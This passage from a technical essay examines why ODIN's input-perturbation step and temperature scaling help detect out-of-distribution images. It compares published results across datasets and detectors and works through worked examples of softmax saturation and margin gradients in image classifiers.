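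This is only a partial replication, because DeVries and Taylor used the same image files as Liang and colleagues and also tuned ε on held-out unfamiliar images. Anything unusual about those files would affect both papers' results.

Other detectors have used the step with scores that measure distance. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, describe the Mahalanobis detector that Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018. It compares an image's features, meaning the activations in one of the network's layers, with the average features of each class. If f is the image's feature vector, μ the mean of the nearest class and Σ the covariance matrix of the features, the score is

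−(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

The Mahalanobis score is the negative squared distance from an image's features to the nearest class, with less weight given to directions in which features normally vary a lot. Raising the score moves the features towards the nearest class. Comparing the average gains of familiar and unfamiliar images is misleading because the slope of a squared distance increases with the distance. Unfamiliar images start farther away, so they gain more from the same movement of their features. Comparing images with equal scores avoids this problem because their distances are also equal.

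Hsu and colleagues report that the step improved or preserved detection with the softmax score, the ODIN score, the Mahalanobis score and several scores of their own, but their results for individual image sets are less uniform. For their own scores, they built each logit as a fraction, with a separate numerator for each class and a denominator shared by all classes. They used the largest numerator, without softmax or temperature, to detect unfamiliar images. They tried three formulas for the numerator, based on an inner product, a squared distance and a cosine similarity between the image's features and a learned vector for each class.

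They published AUROC with and without the step for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. Subtracting one from the other gives the effect of the step in percentage points:

| Unfamiliar set | Inner product | Squared distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | +0.5 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | +1.2 | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| LSUN, cropped | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| LSUN, resized | +0.7 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
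| iSUN, resized | +0.8 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| SVHN | −1.5 | −1.4 | −0.8 |

Most of these changes are small, and some are no larger than the variation between training runs, but their direction is the same for all three scores. The step helped on all the resized sets and hurt on cropped LSUN and SVHN. It also made ODIN worse on cropped LSUN, although ODIN used a different score and different networks.

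### Image sets on which the step does not help

For all three CIFAR-10 networks that Liang and colleagues tested, the best ε for cropped LSUN was 0, so taking no step worked best. For all three networks trained on CIFAR-100, the best ε for the same images was 0.0038, almost the largest value they tried. Hsu and colleagues found a similar reversal, with the step raising AUROC for cropped LSUN on CIFAR-100 by between 0.5 and 2.5 points, depending on the formula. Whether familiar images respond more than unfamiliar ones therefore depends on the classifier as well as on the unfamiliar images.

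Liang and colleagues also used ε = 0 for their MNIST classifier, so its results are no evidence for the step. They are only weak evidence against it, because FPR95 was already 0.2% or lower for every unfamiliar set except typeface characters. For that set, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 10.3% to 8.7% through temperature scaling alone.

The most important exception is images of unseen classes that otherwise resemble the training data. On the held-out classes, two Wide ResNets trained on 80 CIFAR-100 classes gave much the same result as the DenseNet. The best ε was 0.00005 for one, which lowered FPR95 from 80.4% to 78.3%, and 0.0002 for the other, which lowered it from 82.4% to 78.4%. Both used T = 1, so these are again effects of the step alone.

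The pattern varies across datasets. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 images as the unfamiliar set, ODIN lowered FPR95 from 57.1% to 47.2%. With the two datasets swapped, FPR95 fell only from 81.8% to 81.4%. Both temperature scaling and the small step may have contributed to these results, but even together they lowered FPR95 much less than they did on the older test sets.

### Resized photographs

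The largest and most consistent gains on photographs came from sets made by shrinking whole images to 32 × 32 pixels. At T = 1000, the step reduced the CIFAR-10 DenseNet's FPR95 by 5.6 to 7.4 points on the three resized sets, compared with 2.3 points on cropped Tiny ImageNet. In Hsu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, the step raised the cosine score's AUROC by 4.1 points on each resized set, 2.7 on cropped Tiny ImageNet and 0.5 on cropped LSUN.

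The shrinking itself could be partly responsible. A program that shrinks a photograph by dropping pixels, without first averaging neighbouring ones, produces jagged edges and false patterns in fine textures. If the familiar images came from a smoother process, a detector could separate the two groups by how the files were prepared, regardless of what the photographs showed.

The results for the cropped and resized sets may also differ because the images show different things. A small patch of a large photograph often shows only a bit of sky, wall or grass, while a shrunken photograph still shows a whole scene. Liang and colleagues measured the statistical distance between each set and CIFAR-100 using maximum mean discrepancy. It was 0.41 and 0.43 for the two cropped sets, but only 0.09 to 0.12 for the three resized ones. Because the sets differ in content as well as preparation, comparing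 them can't isolate the effect of artefacts.

Resizing artefacts also can't explain the whole effect. The step separated familiar images from noise, which had not been resized, and it helped on cropped sets with CIFAR-100 classifiers. A better test would shrink the same photographs in several ways and measure the response to the step each time, with the network and ε held fixed.

### Choosing the step size

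Liang and colleagues tuned ε on images from the same unfamiliar set that they then used for testing. In real use, nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar images will arrive. The tuning options also included ε = 0, which turns the step off, so if the step did harm on some set, the published result would not show it.

The cross-tuning experiment partly addresses this concern. For the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, tuning on random noise gave the same settings as tuning on resized photographs, so the method could be tuned without the real unfamiliar images. The researchers' conclusion that the choice of tuning images appears unimportant holds for most of their sets, but not for cropped LSUN. Tuning on cropped LSUN raised FPR95 on resized Tiny ImageNet from 7.5% to 14.9%, and tuning on any other set raised FPR95 on cropped LSUN from 8.1% to 13.8%.

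Hsu and colleagues tuned ε without any unfamiliar images. They tried six values between 0.0025 and 0.08, chose the one that produced the highest total score on a validation set of familiar images, and suggested halving it in case it was too large. They reasoned that a step that raises familiar scores a lot should be enough to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. This assumes that unfamiliar scores will rise less, which the procedure doesn't check. The procedure also can't turn the step off, because zero is not one of the candidates.

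When they applied this rule to ODIN with T fixed at 1000, the results depended heavily on the training data. With CIFAR-100, ODIN had a higher AUROC than the plain softmax score on every unfamiliar set, for both a DenseNet and a ResNet-34. With CIFAR-10, ODIN's AUROC on the DenseNet was 0.8 to 3.9 points lower than the softmax score's on all five sets made from Tiny ImageNet, LSUN and iSUN, but higher on SVHN and on noise. ODIN's results varied by several points between training runs, so these lower scores may be partly due to chance.

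Chance is a less plausible explanation for the results with the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, where ODIN did worse than the softmax score on all six image sets. On SVHN, its AUROC was 63.9%, compared with 87.7% for the softmax score. These experiments used the same resized sets on which ODIN had first succeeded, so any artefacts in the files did not guarantee that ODIN would succeed.

Hsu and colleagues quote an AUROC of 98.5% for a version of ODIN tuned on unfamiliar images, using a CIFAR-10 DenseNet and resized Tiny ImageNet. Their own version reached 90.1%. They attribute such gaps to the advantage of tuning on unfamiliar data, although the two figures come from separately trained networks. Their tables do not include ODIN at T = 1000 without the step, so neither the gap nor the failures on CIFAR-10 can be attributed to the step alone.

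### ODIN against the plain softmax score

Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared many detectors on the OpenOOD benchmark. For ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN's average AUROC was 86.26%, compared with 89.83% for the plain softmax score:

| Unfamiliar set | Type | Softmax score | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
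| CIFAR-100 | Near | 87.19% | 82.18% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Near | 88.87% | 83.55% |
| MNIST | Far | 92.63% | 95.24% |
| SVHN | Far | 91.46% | 84.58% |
| Textures | Far | 89.89% | 86.94% |
| Places365 (scenes) | Far | 88.92% | 85.07% |

ODIN did better only on MNIST. Its worse performance on Tiny ImageNet is the most surprising result, because Liang and colleagues had reported an improvement from 94.1% to 98.5% on their resized version of that dataset. Differences in the networks, image preparation and tuning may all have contributed to the discrepancy.

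Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to the step, which they say tends to raise false confidence in near unfamiliar images while barely affecting familiar images that already have high confidence. If they are right about these responses, the original finding does not hold for near images. Their own detector takes steps that lower confidence instead.

Their results on CIFAR-10 fit this diagnosis only partly. ODIN lost an average of 5.2 points on the near sets and 2.8 on the far sets, but its largest loss was on SVHN, which is a far set. The diagnosis works better for the other datasets. On CIFAR-100, ODIN was 0.4 points worse than the softmax score on the near sets and 1.5 points better on the far sets. On ImageNet, it was 1.3 points worse on the near sets and 4.2 points better on the far ones. (The text of the paper describes ODIN as weaker on the far ImageNet sets, but the paper's own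 table contradicts this for the standard model.)

Hsu and colleagues found a similar split using larger images, with ODIN better than the softmax score at detecting a change of style but worse at detecting a new class. They trained a classifier on photographs of 173 kinds of object from DomainNet, a collection that also includes sketches and quick drawings. When the unfamiliar inputs were photographs of other kinds of object, ODIN's AUROC was 69.9%, compared with 75.1% for the softmax score. When they were sketches of the same 173 kinds, ODIN's AUROC was 80.7%, compared with 75.5%. For quick drawings of those kinds, the figures were 96.4% and 78.8%.

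Differences between networks can be as large as differences between image sets. Chen and colleagues also tested four CIFAR-10 models trained to withstand corrupted or altered images. On these models, ODIN's average AUROC ranged from 12.9 points below that of the softmax score to 0.3 points above it.

All of these comparisons combine the effect of the step with that of the temperature, which can reorder images by itself, so ODIN's losses don't show that unfamiliar images responded more strongly to the step. For two of the training sets, the results of Chen and colleagues allow a rough separation of the two effects, because they include a softmax score with temperature scaling but no step. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, ODIN's AUROC was 1.0 point lower than that score's on the near sets and 0.5 points higher on the far sets. With ImageNet, it was 2.4 points lower on the near sets and 1.9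 points higher on the far sets. This is what the diagnosis predicts if the two methods used similar temperatures, which is uncertain. The main CIFAR-10 comparison doesn't include such a score, so the cause of ODIN's 3.6-point deficit there is still unknown.

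## How temperature and saturation decide which input responds more

ODIN perturbs the input slightly and divides the logits by a large temperature. The temperature controls how much the score changes when the margins grow. Changing the temperature can therefore change whether a familiar or an unfamiliar image responds more strongly, even with the same network and the same changes in margin.

### The gradient of the log score

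Let mⱼ be an image's margin over rival class j, and let A be the sum of exp(−mⱼ/T) over all rivals. The softmax score S is 1/(1 + A), so log S = −log(1 + A). Differentiating with respect to the input gives

∇ log S = (1/T) Σⱼ [exp(−mⱼ/T) / (1 + A)] ∇mⱼ

The fraction in brackets is pⱼ, the probability of rival j at temperature T. The gradient is therefore

∇ log S = (1/T) Σⱼ pⱼ ∇mⱼ

Each rival adds its probability times the slope of its margin. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) derives the same kind of sum at T = 1 for attacks that push an image towards a chosen class.

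The rivals' probabilities sum to 1 − S, so the log score saturates as S approaches 1. At T = 1, the rivals of an image with a score of 0.99 have a total probability of only 0.01, so the slope of its log score is very small even if every margin is steep. The slope of the score itself is also multiplied by S, which makes little difference when S is close to 1. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) points out that above a confidence of about 0.99, the softmax gives nearly the same confidence to an image and to another one ten times as far from the decision boundary.

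At a large T, all N classes have probabilities close to 1/N, however confident the network is at T = 1. The gradient is then approximately

∇ log S ≈ ((N − 1) / (N T)) ∇m̄

where m̄ is the mean margin. The factor 1/T makes every response tiny, but it is the same for all images and so has no effect on which responds more. How large T has to be depends on how much the margins differ. If two rivals' margins differ by 20, their weights differ by 18% at T = 100 and by 2% at T = 1000.

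Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give an extreme example of saturation. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with 100 gradient steps meant to lower the probability of the correct class. The probabilities were so close to 0 and 1 that almost every entry of the gradient was rounded to zero. The attack failed, so the classifier looked robust. Dividing the logits by a constant of up to 1,000, which changes none of the predicted labels, made the attack far more effective. They chose this classifier to illustrate the problem, so most networks are probably less saturated.

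Saturation affects a sign step less than it affects ordinary gradient steps. The sign step moves every input value by ε, however small its derivative, unless the derivative rounds to exactly zero. A confident image can therefore move as far as any other, and its margins can grow just as much, but its score rises only slightly.

The temperature also affects the direction of the step. Suppose a three-class network gives an image probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 at T = 1, and brightening one pixel raises the top class's margin over the more likely rival at a rate of 1 but lowers its margin over the other rival at a rate of 3. At T = 1 the pixel's derivative is 0.09 × 1 − 0.01 × 3 = 0.06, so the step brightens the pixel. At T = 1000 both rivals have probabilities of about 1/3, so the derivative is negative and the step darkens the pixel. The two steps can therefore produce quite different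 images, and a step chosen at T = 1000 can lower the score at T = 1.

### One pair of images at several temperatures

In this invented example, a ten-class network gives the top class a margin of 12 over each of the other nine classes for a familiar image, and a margin of 5 for an unfamiliar one. A small step raises the familiar image's margins by 4.2 and the unfamiliar image's by 2.1. For each image, the other nine classes are equally likely, so they have equal weights at every temperature and the step does not depend on temperature.

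The softmax score is 1/(1 + 9 exp(−m/T)), where m is the common margin. It rises by these amounts:

| Temperature | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.172 |
| 5 | 0.189 | 0.083 |
| 1000 | 0.00038 | 0.00019 |

At T = 1, the unfamiliar image's score rises from 0.943 to 0.993, while the familiar image's score starts at 0.99994 and can rise by at most 0.00006. The unfamiliar image responds about 900 times as strongly, although its margins grew half as much. Above a temperature of about 3.5, the familiar image responds more strongly, and at T = 1000 the responses are almost exactly proportional to the changes in margin.

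So unfamiliar inputs could respond more than familiar ones in ordinary softmax scores but not in ODIN's scores, even with the same images and the same network.

However, the change of order doesn't make this pair easier to tell apart. Temperature can reorder images only if some have uneven margins. Here the margin after the step is 16.2 for the familiar image and 7.1 for the unfamiliar one, so the familiar image ranks higher at every temperature. The size of a response is therefore a poor guide to detection when the images start far apart.

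### The ceiling on finite steps

The gradient formula is exact only for infinitesimal steps. A log score can't rise above zero, so an image that starts at a confidence of 0.943 can gain at most −log 0.943, or 0.059. The linear rule doesn't account for this limit. For the unfamiliar image above, it predicts a gain of 0.057 × 2.1 = 0.120, about twice the maximum. The actual gain is 0.051.

If the same image's margins had risen by 4.2 instead, the linear rule would have predicted a gain of 0.240, but the actual gain would have been 0.058, only 13% more than with half that margin increase. For a confident image with equal rivals, a margin increase of Δ at T = 1 raises the log score by about (1 − S)(1 − e^(−Δ)), while the linear rule predicts (1 − S)Δ. The linear prediction is about 5% too high when Δ is 0.1 and 58% too high when Δ is 1.

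*Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) shows softmax confidence saturating in practice. When an attack altered images over many iterations, their confidence reached almost 100% after only a couple, but the logits kept rising throughout. Someone looking only at the confidence would have thought the later iterations had no effect.

This matters for reading ODIN's results at T = 1, because Liang and colleagues plotted slopes. A familiar image whose slope is twice that of an equally confident unfamiliar image may gain only slightly more confidence from a real step. A detector can still use that small difference. With the numbers above, two images that start at 0.943 would end at 0.993 and 0.9991, and a threshold of 0.995 would separate them. But once an image's margin over each of nine rivals reaches about 20, 32-bit arithmetic rounds its score to exactly 1, and the detector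 can no longer rank such images by score.

At T = 1000, the scores are too far below the ceiling for it to noticeably affect the gains. The linear rule predicts log-score gains of 0.00378 and 0.00189 for the original pair of images, and the actual gains are 0.00377 and 0.00189. This helps explain why ODIN's detection got worse at very large ε, which Liang and colleagues attributed to higher-order terms. They saw the decline at T = 1000, where the softmax is almost linear for margins of ordinary size, so the higher-order terms must come mainly from the network, whose margins don't keep growing at their initial rate.

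### Comparing images that start from the same score

An equal-score comparison removes the difference in saturation at T = 1. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a paper on tracing the influence of training data on language models, shows that the gradient of a log probability is exactly 1 − p times the gradient of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Although the paper uses gradients with respect to a model's weights, the identity depends only on the softmax and so also holds for input gradients:

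∇ log S = (1 − S) ∇ log(S / (1 − S))

The log-odds gradient is a weighted average of the margin gradients, with weights pⱼ/(1 − S) that sum to one. Two images with the same score have the same factor 1 − S, so if one has a larger gradient, the difference must come from this average.

At T = 1, familiar images can therefore have steeper confidence than unfamiliar images with the same score, as Liang and colleagues found, even though probabilities are unusually flat near the training data, as Novak and colleagues found. Suppose that familiar images have log-odds twice as steep as unfamiliar ones at every score, and that 90% of the familiar images score 0.9999 while all the other images, familiar and unfamiliar, score 0.90. The slope of a probability is p(1 − p) times the slope of its log-odds, so if the unfamiliar log-odds have a slope of 1, the average slope of the score is 0.090 for unfamiliar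 images and 0.018 for familiar ones. The familiar images are five times flatter on average, even though those that score 0.90 are twice as steep as the unfamiliar images.

The low-scoring familiar images that set the FPR95 threshold are also the least saturated. This helps explain how the step could lower FPR95 so much on random noise at T = 1.

A weakness of the comparison at T = 1 is that two images with the same score can divide their rival weight differently. One image might have a single close rival, while the other has nine equal ones. Averaging several margin gradients tends to cancel the parts where they disagree, so the image with one close rival can have the larger gradient even if its logits are no steeper.

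To see how large this effect could be, suppose that the gradients of all ten logits have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. With one rival, the log-odds gradient is the difference between two of them and has length √2, or 1.41. With nine equal rivals, it is the top logit's gradient minus the average of nine others, and its length is √(1 + 1/9), or 1.05. The first is 34% longer although the logits have the same slopes in both cases. (These are Euclidean lengths. The 1-norms, which determine the response to a sign step, would differ by about as much if the gradients were spread evenly over many pixels.)

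The weight on rival classes does seem to be spread less evenly for familiar images. This may account for part of the difference that Liang and colleagues found at T = 1, rather than the steepness of the margins, but it is unclear how large a part.

The comparison at T = 1000 avoids this problem because every rival has nearly the same weight. Images with the same score at T = 1000 also have nearly the same mean margin, which guards against the possibility that familiar images have steeper margins merely because their logits are larger. Doubling all of an image's logits would double both its mean margin and the slope, so it would be compared with different images. The T = 1000 comparison is therefore the better evidence that familiar images have a steeper mean margin.

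### ODIN's own account of temperature

Liang and colleagues explained the benefit of a high temperature without reference to the step. They analysed how the unmodified images score, using an approximation to the softmax for large T:

S ≈ 1 / [N − (N − 1)U₁/T + (N − 1)U₂/(2T²)]

U₁ is the mean margin and U₂ is the mean of the squared margins. Under this approximation, images rank by U₁ − U₂/(2T), so an image's score rises with U₁ and falls with U₂.

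In a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, familiar images tended to have a larger U₁ and, among images with the same U₁, a larger U₂. Since U₂ equals U₁² plus the variance of the margins, familiar images tended to have more varied margins than unfamiliar ones with the same U₁. The researchers suggest this happens because some classes share features. For a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog, the logit for "cat" was close to the logit for "dog", while those for vehicles were much lower. A Tiny ImageNet crop also had one large logit, but the others were close together.

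Familiar images therefore have an advantage from U₁ and a disadvantage from U₂, and a high temperature removes the disadvantage. Liang and colleagues proved that as T grows without limit, the error of a detector without the perturbation step approaches the error of one that uses only U₁. In their experiments, raising T beyond about 100 made little difference.

An invented example shows how this can change a ranking. A familiar image of a dog has a margin of 2 over "cat" and 11 over each of eight other classes. An unfamiliar image has a margin of 6 over all nine rivals:

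| | U₁ | U₂ | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, one close rival | 10 | 108 | 0.881 | 0.10090 |
| Unfamiliar, equal rivals | 6 | 36 | 0.978 | 0.10054 |

At T = 1, the dog image loses more from its one close rival than it gains from its eight distant ones, so the unfamiliar image ranks higher. At T = 1000, the dog image ranks higher because its mean margin is larger.

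The explanation is sound for high temperatures, but its formula is unreliable near T = 1. For these two images, U₁ − U₂/(2T) gives T = 9 as the temperature where the order changes, but the order actually changes at about T = 1.9. The approximation replaces exp(−m/T) with the first three terms of its series. For a margin of 11 at T = 1, these terms add up to 50.5, while the true value is about 0.00002.

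The same qualitative conclusion follows more simply, and without an approximation, from the convexity of the exponential function. At any temperature T, making an image's margins more uneven while keeping their mean fixed increases the sum of exp(−mⱼ/T), which lowers the score. This penalty shrinks as T rises.

Uneven margins also affect the step. At T = 1, "cat" has 99.9% of the rival weight for the dog image above, so the step mostly widens the margin between dog and cat. At T = 1000, it raises the average margin over all nine rivals. If familiar images respond more strongly at both temperatures, that is two findings, one mostly about the closest rivals and the other about the average margin.

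U₁ and U₂ are less useful for unfamiliar images that resemble the training classes. Changing the temperature can't separate images whose margins are nearly the same. Liang and colleagues compared an image of an apple, one of the 80 CIFAR-100 classes used for training, with an image of a red pepper, from a held-out class. The network's logits were quite similar for both images, and in each case the second- and third-largest logits were close to the largest. This is only one pair of images, but it is consistent with the poor detection results for the held-out classes.

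### Confidence scores that stay away from saturation

If saturation is the obstacle at T = 1, an unsaturated score should not need a high temperature. The confidence output c that DeVries and Taylor trained, which rose more for familiar images without any temperature scaling, is a sigmoid, c = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a single confidence logit. Its input gradient is

∇c = c(1 − c) ∇z

The sigmoid flattens near 1, as the softmax does. DeVries and Taylor found that their confidence estimate c often drifted towards 1 for all training images, which made it useless. To prevent this, they set a target, called the budget, for the average of −log c. They increased the penalty on low confidence when the average rose above the budget and reduced it when the average fell below.

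The researchers set a budget of 0.3 for the detection experiments. If training met that target exactly, the geometric mean of c over the training images was e^(−0.3), or 0.74. Many images could still have had values near 1, with a smaller number of low values bringing the mean down. But the researchers chose the budget so that the best detection threshold would be about 0.5, where c(1 − c) reaches its maximum of 0.25. The images near the threshold, whose ranking decides the detection error, were therefore far from saturation.

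The stronger response of familiar images doesn't prove that they have the steeper confidence logit, because a sigmoid is flat at both ends. A familiar image with c = 0.70 has a slope factor of 0.21, while an unfamiliar one with c = 0.05 has a factor of 0.05, so the familiar image would respond about four times as strongly to the same small change in z. DeVries and Taylor did not compare images with equal values of c, so saturation at the low end could explain their observation.

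Such a comparison would be easier to interpret than the one for the softmax score at T = 1, because c depends on only one logit. Images with the same c therefore have the same slope factor, and there are no other logits whose weights could differ.

Hsu and colleagues instead let the temperature depend on the image. They interpret the shared denominator of their logits, which always lies between 0 and 1, as a learned temperature. Responses in the resulting softmax score aren't easy to compare, because the factor 1/T varies between images.

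### What the temperature leaves unexplained

A high temperature can make familiar images respond more strongly only if their mean margin grows more than that of unfamiliar images. Suppose the changes in margin in the first example were swapped, so that the familiar image gained 2.1 and the unfamiliar one 4.2. The unfamiliar image would then respond more strongly at both T = 1 and T = 1000. Saturation therefore explains why a difference in margin slopes can be hidden at T = 1, but not why the difference exists.

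Familiar inputs may not always respond more strongly at high temperatures. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) found that the perturbation did not further improve detection in ImageNet experiments with T = 1000, so it used ODIN with ε = 0 in its comparisons. This doesn't mean that unfamiliar images responded more strongly, because detection would also have stayed the same if both groups had responded equally, or if familiar images had responded more strongly only when they were far from the threshold.

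Removing the softmax doesn't guarantee a benefit either. The inner-product score that Hsu and colleagues used has no upper limit, so saturation can't explain why the perturbation step made it worse at separating house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. Saturation also only partly explains the complaint by Chen and colleagues that ODIN's step barely affects confident familiar images. It would account for a small response at T = 1, but at T = 1000 the scores of those images have as much room to rise as any others, so a small response would have to come from the margins.

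ODIN's results give little direct support for the predicted change of order with temperature. Liang and colleagues published the overall distribution of gradient norms only for T = 1000. For T = 1 they published averages for images with equal scores, which remove the effect that should favour unfamiliar images. A direct test would record the margins of familiar and unfamiliar images before and after one fixed step, then calculate the scores at a range of temperatures. The step must stay the same across temperatures, because a new one would change the images as well as the scores. If unfamiliar images responded more at low temperatures and familiar ones at high temperatures, the recorded margins would show how much of the change was due to saturation and how much to uneven rivals.

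## Why class margins may be steeper at familiar inputs

A high temperature can reveal a difference in margin slopes, but something else has to create it. Liang and colleagues left the cause open, suggesting only that a better understanding of it could lead to further insights. There are at least four candidates:

- Training enlarges the margins of familiar inputs, and large margins bring steep slopes.
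- Familiar inputs activate class-specific features through which gradients flow back to the pixels.
- Familiar inputs contain the fragile patterns that adversarial attacks exploit.
- The unfamiliar test images have pixel statistics that produce small gradients, whatever the images show.

Liang and colleagues drew the link to adversarial attacks. The other three explanations are inferences from research on other questions, and more than one of the four could be true.

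### Margin growth

Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. With two classes, it equals log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin of the correct class over the other. Raising m from 5 to 10 lowers the loss from 0.0067 to 0.00005, and no finite margin brings it to zero. Larger margins therefore continue to lower the loss even after the network classifies every training image correctly.

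*Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) locates this growth in the lengths of the image's feature vector and the class's weight vector. A logit is the product of these two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors, plus a bias. Pushing the probability of the correct class towards 1 forces both lengths up.

In Liang and colleagues' DenseNet, held-out familiar images tended to have larger mean margins than unfamiliar images, so they seem to benefit too. If larger margins need steeper slopes, familiar images should also respond more to a confidence-raising step.

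However, growth alone would not make margins steeper at familiar images than at unfamiliar ones. Doubling all the weights in the last layer, for example, doubles every margin and its slope at every input, so slopes that were equal at a familiar and an unfamiliar image stay equal. To create a difference, training has to enlarge the margins of familiar images selectively.

In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) make a similar objection to the idea that cross-entropy explains why familiar images have longer feature vectors. When they trained a network with weight decay, its feature vectors became shorter overall during training, but those of familiar images were still clearly longer than those of unfamiliar ones.

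### A lower limit on the gradient

The step from large margins to steep slopes can be made exact for ReLU networks. Suppose first that the network has no biases, the constants that units add to their inputs. Multiplying an image x by a positive number k then multiplies every activation by k and switches no unit on or off, so each logit f satisfies f(kx) = k f(x). Differentiating with respect to k and setting k = 1 gives

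f(x) = ∇f(x) · x = Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ) xᵢ

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, extended this to networks with biases by treating each bias as the weight on an extra input:

f(x) = ∇f(x) · x + Σₖ (∂f/∂bₖ) bₖ

*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) applies the decomposition to each class separately and confirms it numerically to within rounding error. Subtracting a rival's logit from the top logit therefore gives the same kind of formula for a margin:

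m(x) = ∇m(x) · x + β(x)

Here β is the total contribution of the biases to the margin. The product ∇m · x can't be larger in size than the gradient's 1-norm times the largest input value, so

‖∇m(x)‖₁ ≥ |m(x) − β(x)| / maxᵢ |xᵢ|

Srinivas and Fleuret wanted to show which parts of an image a prediction depends on. Using their decomposition to explain ODIN is an inference.

If β is zero and the brightest pixel value is 1, the gradient's 1-norm is at least 12 for a margin of 12 and at least 5 for a margin of 5. A sign step of 0.0014 would raise these margins by at least about 0.017 and 0.007. The minimum increase is larger for the image with the larger margin, as the explanation requires.

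But the limit is very loose. In a network without biases, multiplying the image by 1.0014 achieves the guaranteed increase and changes no pixel by more than 0.0014. A sign step usually produces a far larger increase. If an attack removes a margin m by changing each pixel by at most 0.03, the gradient's 1-norm must be at least m/0.03, or about 33m, somewhere between the original image and the attacked one, whereas the limit is only about m.

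The lower limit on the gradient's 1-norm is loose because positive and negative derivatives cancel in the margin but not in the 1-norm. For example, if an image has 3,072 input values, all equal to 0.5, in a network without biases, and half of the margin's derivatives are 0.011 and the other half are −0.009, then the margin is 0.5 × 1,536 × 0.002, or 1.5. The lower limit is therefore 3.1, but the actual 1-norm is 1,536 × 0.020, or 30.7, which is ten times as large. An unfamiliar image with a smaller margin but more cancellation could easily have a larger gradient than a familiar one.

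Margin size also doesn't explain the most important measurement. Liang and colleagues found that familiar images tended to have larger gradients than unfamiliar ones with the same softmax score, even though images with the same score at T = 1000 have nearly the same mean margin. The lower limit would also be the same for two such images if the biases contributed equally to their mean margins and their largest pixel values were equal. Larger margins could account for some of the overall difference between familiar and unfamiliar images, but the difference at equal scores needs another cause.

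### How biases defeat the limit

With biases, even a large margin can have no slope at all. Srinivas and Fleuret discuss the function

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

At x = 2 the ReLU unit is off, so the output f comes entirely from the first bias. It equals 1 and its slope is zero. At x = 0.5, f is only 0.5, but its slope is 1. If f were a margin, x = 2 would have the larger margin but wouldn't respond to a small change in x.

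Biases may matter a lot in the networks used for detection. DenseNets and ResNets use batch normalisation, which subtracts a stored average from each unit's input and so acts as an additional, implicit bias. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, adds that fewer ReLU units are active in deep layers, which shrinks the gradients, so the biases make up a substantial part of the output.

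The division between the gradient term and the bias term is also partly arbitrary. Suppose a margin depends on one pixel as m = 10x + 2. At x = 0.5 the margin is 7, and the gradient term is 5. Many networks first subtract an average brightness from each pixel. If that average is 0.5, the same function becomes 10x′ + 7, where x′ = x − 0.5, and the gradient term at the same image is zero. The slope is still 10, but the gradient term, which gave a lower limit of 10 on the slope before the subtraction, now gives no useful limit.

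Training a network without biases or batch normalisation would be a fair test of margin growth. The gradient term would equal the whole margin in such a network, so any tendency of large margins to produce steep slopes should be strongest there. Recording the gradient and bias terms in an ordinary network would show which one accounts for the larger margins of familiar images.

### Feature activation

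The second explanation concerns the last hidden layer. Let aₖ be the activation of unit k there, and let w_yk and w_jk be the weights from that unit to the top class y and a rival j. Apart from biases, the margin is the sum of (w_yk − w_jk) aₖ over all units. Its gradient is

∇mⱼ = Σₖ (w_yk − w_jk) ∇aₖ

A ReLU unit that is off has a zero gradient, so small changes to the pixels affect the margin only through active units. If familiar images activate more of the units that favour one class, these changes can raise the margin through more units.

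Larger activations for familiar images are well documented. Park and colleagues explain them by showing that the feature norm, here the sum of the activations in a hidden layer, can act as the confidence of a classifier hidden in that layer. For each image, the final logits equal a matrix of coefficients times the layer's activations. Replacing every coefficient with its sign, +1 or −1, gives a cruder classifier. If the coefficients for the top class are positive for exactly the units that are on, that class's logit in the cruder classifier is the sum of all the activations, which is the feature norm.

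The match is only approximate in practice. In a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the researchers found that the gap between the feature norm and the hidden classifier's top logit shrank during training. Familiar images then have larger norms for the same reason their predictions have higher confidence, so the norm is not independent evidence of why their margins are steep.

In Park and colleagues' experiments with CIFAR-10, familiar images had fewer active units in the last hidden layer than unfamiliar ones, which contradicts the simplest version of the explanation. The familiar images had larger norms because their active units were more strongly activated. *DAVIS* (2026) reports a compatible pattern, in which the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images was larger for maximum activation than for mean activation.

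Park and colleagues' detector divides the feature norm by the number of active units, which gives the average activation of those units. This raised the AUROC from 92.4% to 94.9% for CIFAR-10 and from 58.0% to 92.3% for ImageNet, where the plain norm was only slightly better than guessing. We therefore can't safely claim that familiar images generally have larger feature norms. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) also reports feature norms that violate the assumptions behind this detector, and suggests that such detectors may need special training schemes.

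A unit's activation strength matters less for the gradient than one might expect, because the slope of a ReLU unit is the same whether its activation is 0.1 or 10. A strong activation guarantees a steep slope only through the lower limit derived above, applied to the activation rather than a margin, and biases and cancellation weaken that guarantee in the same way. Other things being equal, fewer active units should mean a smaller gradient, the opposite of what Liang and colleagues found.

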